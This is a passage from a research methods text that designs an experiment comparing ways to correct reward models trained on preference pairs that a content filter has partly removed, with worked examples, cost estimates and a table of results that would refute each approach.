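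A random half of the pairs would face a looser setting, which serves as the instrument. If this setting releases 60% of pairs to one group and 80% to the other, the flagged answer's share of surviving choices is 43%. The two-step formula, applied to shares of 25% and 43% at pass rates of 20% and 70%, gives an estimate of 53%. This is close to the true 50%, even though a trait with two values is far from the normal distribution the formula assumes.

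If the strict setting released 5% and 15% instead of 10% and 30%, it would halve the pass rate but leave the mixture of users the same. An instrument that switched between those two settings would not change the observed share, so the Heckman correction would wrongly indicate no hidden selection. A real filter could behave this way, so the experiment should include this kind of instrument as well as one that changes the mixture.

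**The screening depends on the choice.** As in the earlier example, the filter deletes three quarters of the pairs where the user chose the flagged answer and none of the others.

### The five arms

All the reward models should start from the same language model and train with the same settings. Researchers should choose those settings using only the surviving pairs, because a real developer could not tune a correction on judgements that the filter removed.

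The uncorrected arm trains on the surviving pairs as they are. The weighted arm runs once with the true propensities and once with propensities estimated from the text. The Heckman arm uses the probit version for pairwise choices, with and without the instrument. It should also run with a random number in place of the instrument, because Ovaisi and colleagues got better rankings without any instrument. If the random number improved the results, something other than the correction would be helping.

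The truncated arm uses the known deletion rule. When the filter keeps one quarter of the choices of A and all the choices of B, the observed log odds are the true log odds plus ln(1/4), or −1.39. Including this constant in the training loss recovers the true gap of 0.41 from the observed −0.98 in that example. With the filter that uses only the text, the constant is zero and this arm is identical to the uncorrected one, so the test needs no separate truncated model.

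The audit arm adds the true judgements for 1,000 randomly chosen blocked pairs, each weighted by one over its chance of being chosen. Repeating it with 200 and 5,000 pairs would show how quickly the benefit grows. A fair comparison also needs a version of the uncorrected arm with 1,000 extra passed pairs, since any additional labels might help.

Two reference models help interpret the results. One is trained on all the pairs, including those the filter removed, and shows the best that a correction could achieve. The other is trained on a random sample of pairs, as many as passed the filter. If it does as badly as the uncorrected model, the problem is too little data, not selection.

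### Scoring passed outputs, blocked outputs and new ones

On the reserved prompts, the researchers should report accuracy separately for pairs in which both answers, only one, or neither would pass. They should also report how well the predicted probabilities match the observed choices, because accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the reward gaps between answers. Doubling every gap leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving the penalty β, which lets the chatbot drift further from its starting behaviour.

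Each reward model should then train a chatbot, or at least select among many samples from one. Lamparth and colleagues recommend at least two starting chatbots from different families, because a correction that works with one can fail with another. Human annotators should rate the new replies separately for helpfulness and harm, so that a refusal doesn't always count as a success, as it did in Wang and colleagues' test. Researchers should also record refusal rates, length, expressed confidence and flattery, any of which might change as a side effect.

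The chatbots need testing both with the filter running and without it, because the argument for training on passed outputs applies only to a chatbot that stays behind its filter. The other approaches are meant to estimate users' approval of all outputs, including those the filter blocks.

A well-funded research group could afford the labelling. Five arms and two reference models are each used to train two starting chatbots. Testing each resulting chatbot on 500 prompts produces 7,000 comparisons for each kind of filtering, or 21,000 for all three. If three annotators each spend three minutes on every comparison, the labelling takes 3,150 hours and costs about $28,000 at the $9 an hour mentioned earlier. Also testing without the filter could as much as double the cost. A win rate from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and repeated training runs can differ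 by several more, so the experiment could detect only large advantages.

### Results that would refute each view

Each approach should face the conditions its supporters consider most favourable. Failure there would be hard to explain away.

| View | Favourable conditions | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Train on what passed | The same filter stays in place during training and use | A corrected reward model produces a clearly better chatbot behind that filter |
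| Reweight | The filter reads only the text and releases a known share of flagged answers | Weighting is no more accurate than no correction on pairs with flagged answers |
| Model the filter | Hidden groups, with a random setting that changes the mixture of survivors | The estimates stay as biased as before, or a random number works as well as the instrument |
| Use the truncated likelihood | Deletion depends on the choice at a known rate | The rewards of flagged answers remain too low |
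| Label blocked outputs | The filter blocks every flagged answer | 1,000 audited pairs help no more than 1,000 extra passed pairs |

If the reward model is well specified, a tie between reweighted and unweighted training would mean only that the weights were unnecessary. The researchers should repeat this part with a small reward model that can't fit the data exactly, so that the weights could make a difference.

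In the condition closest to many real filters, the filter blocks every flagged answer, so the weighted arm is identical to the uncorrected one and only the audit arm has any judgements of flagged answers. If the other arms were still almost as accurate on blocked pairs as the model trained on everything, the case for audits would be much weaker, because what users like about permitted answers would also predict what they like about forbidden ones.

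A company could run a more realistic version by testing the same arms on ratings collected while a new filter flags outputs without blocking them. The hidden traits would be real account histories, so nobody would have to invent how they relate to users' preferences.
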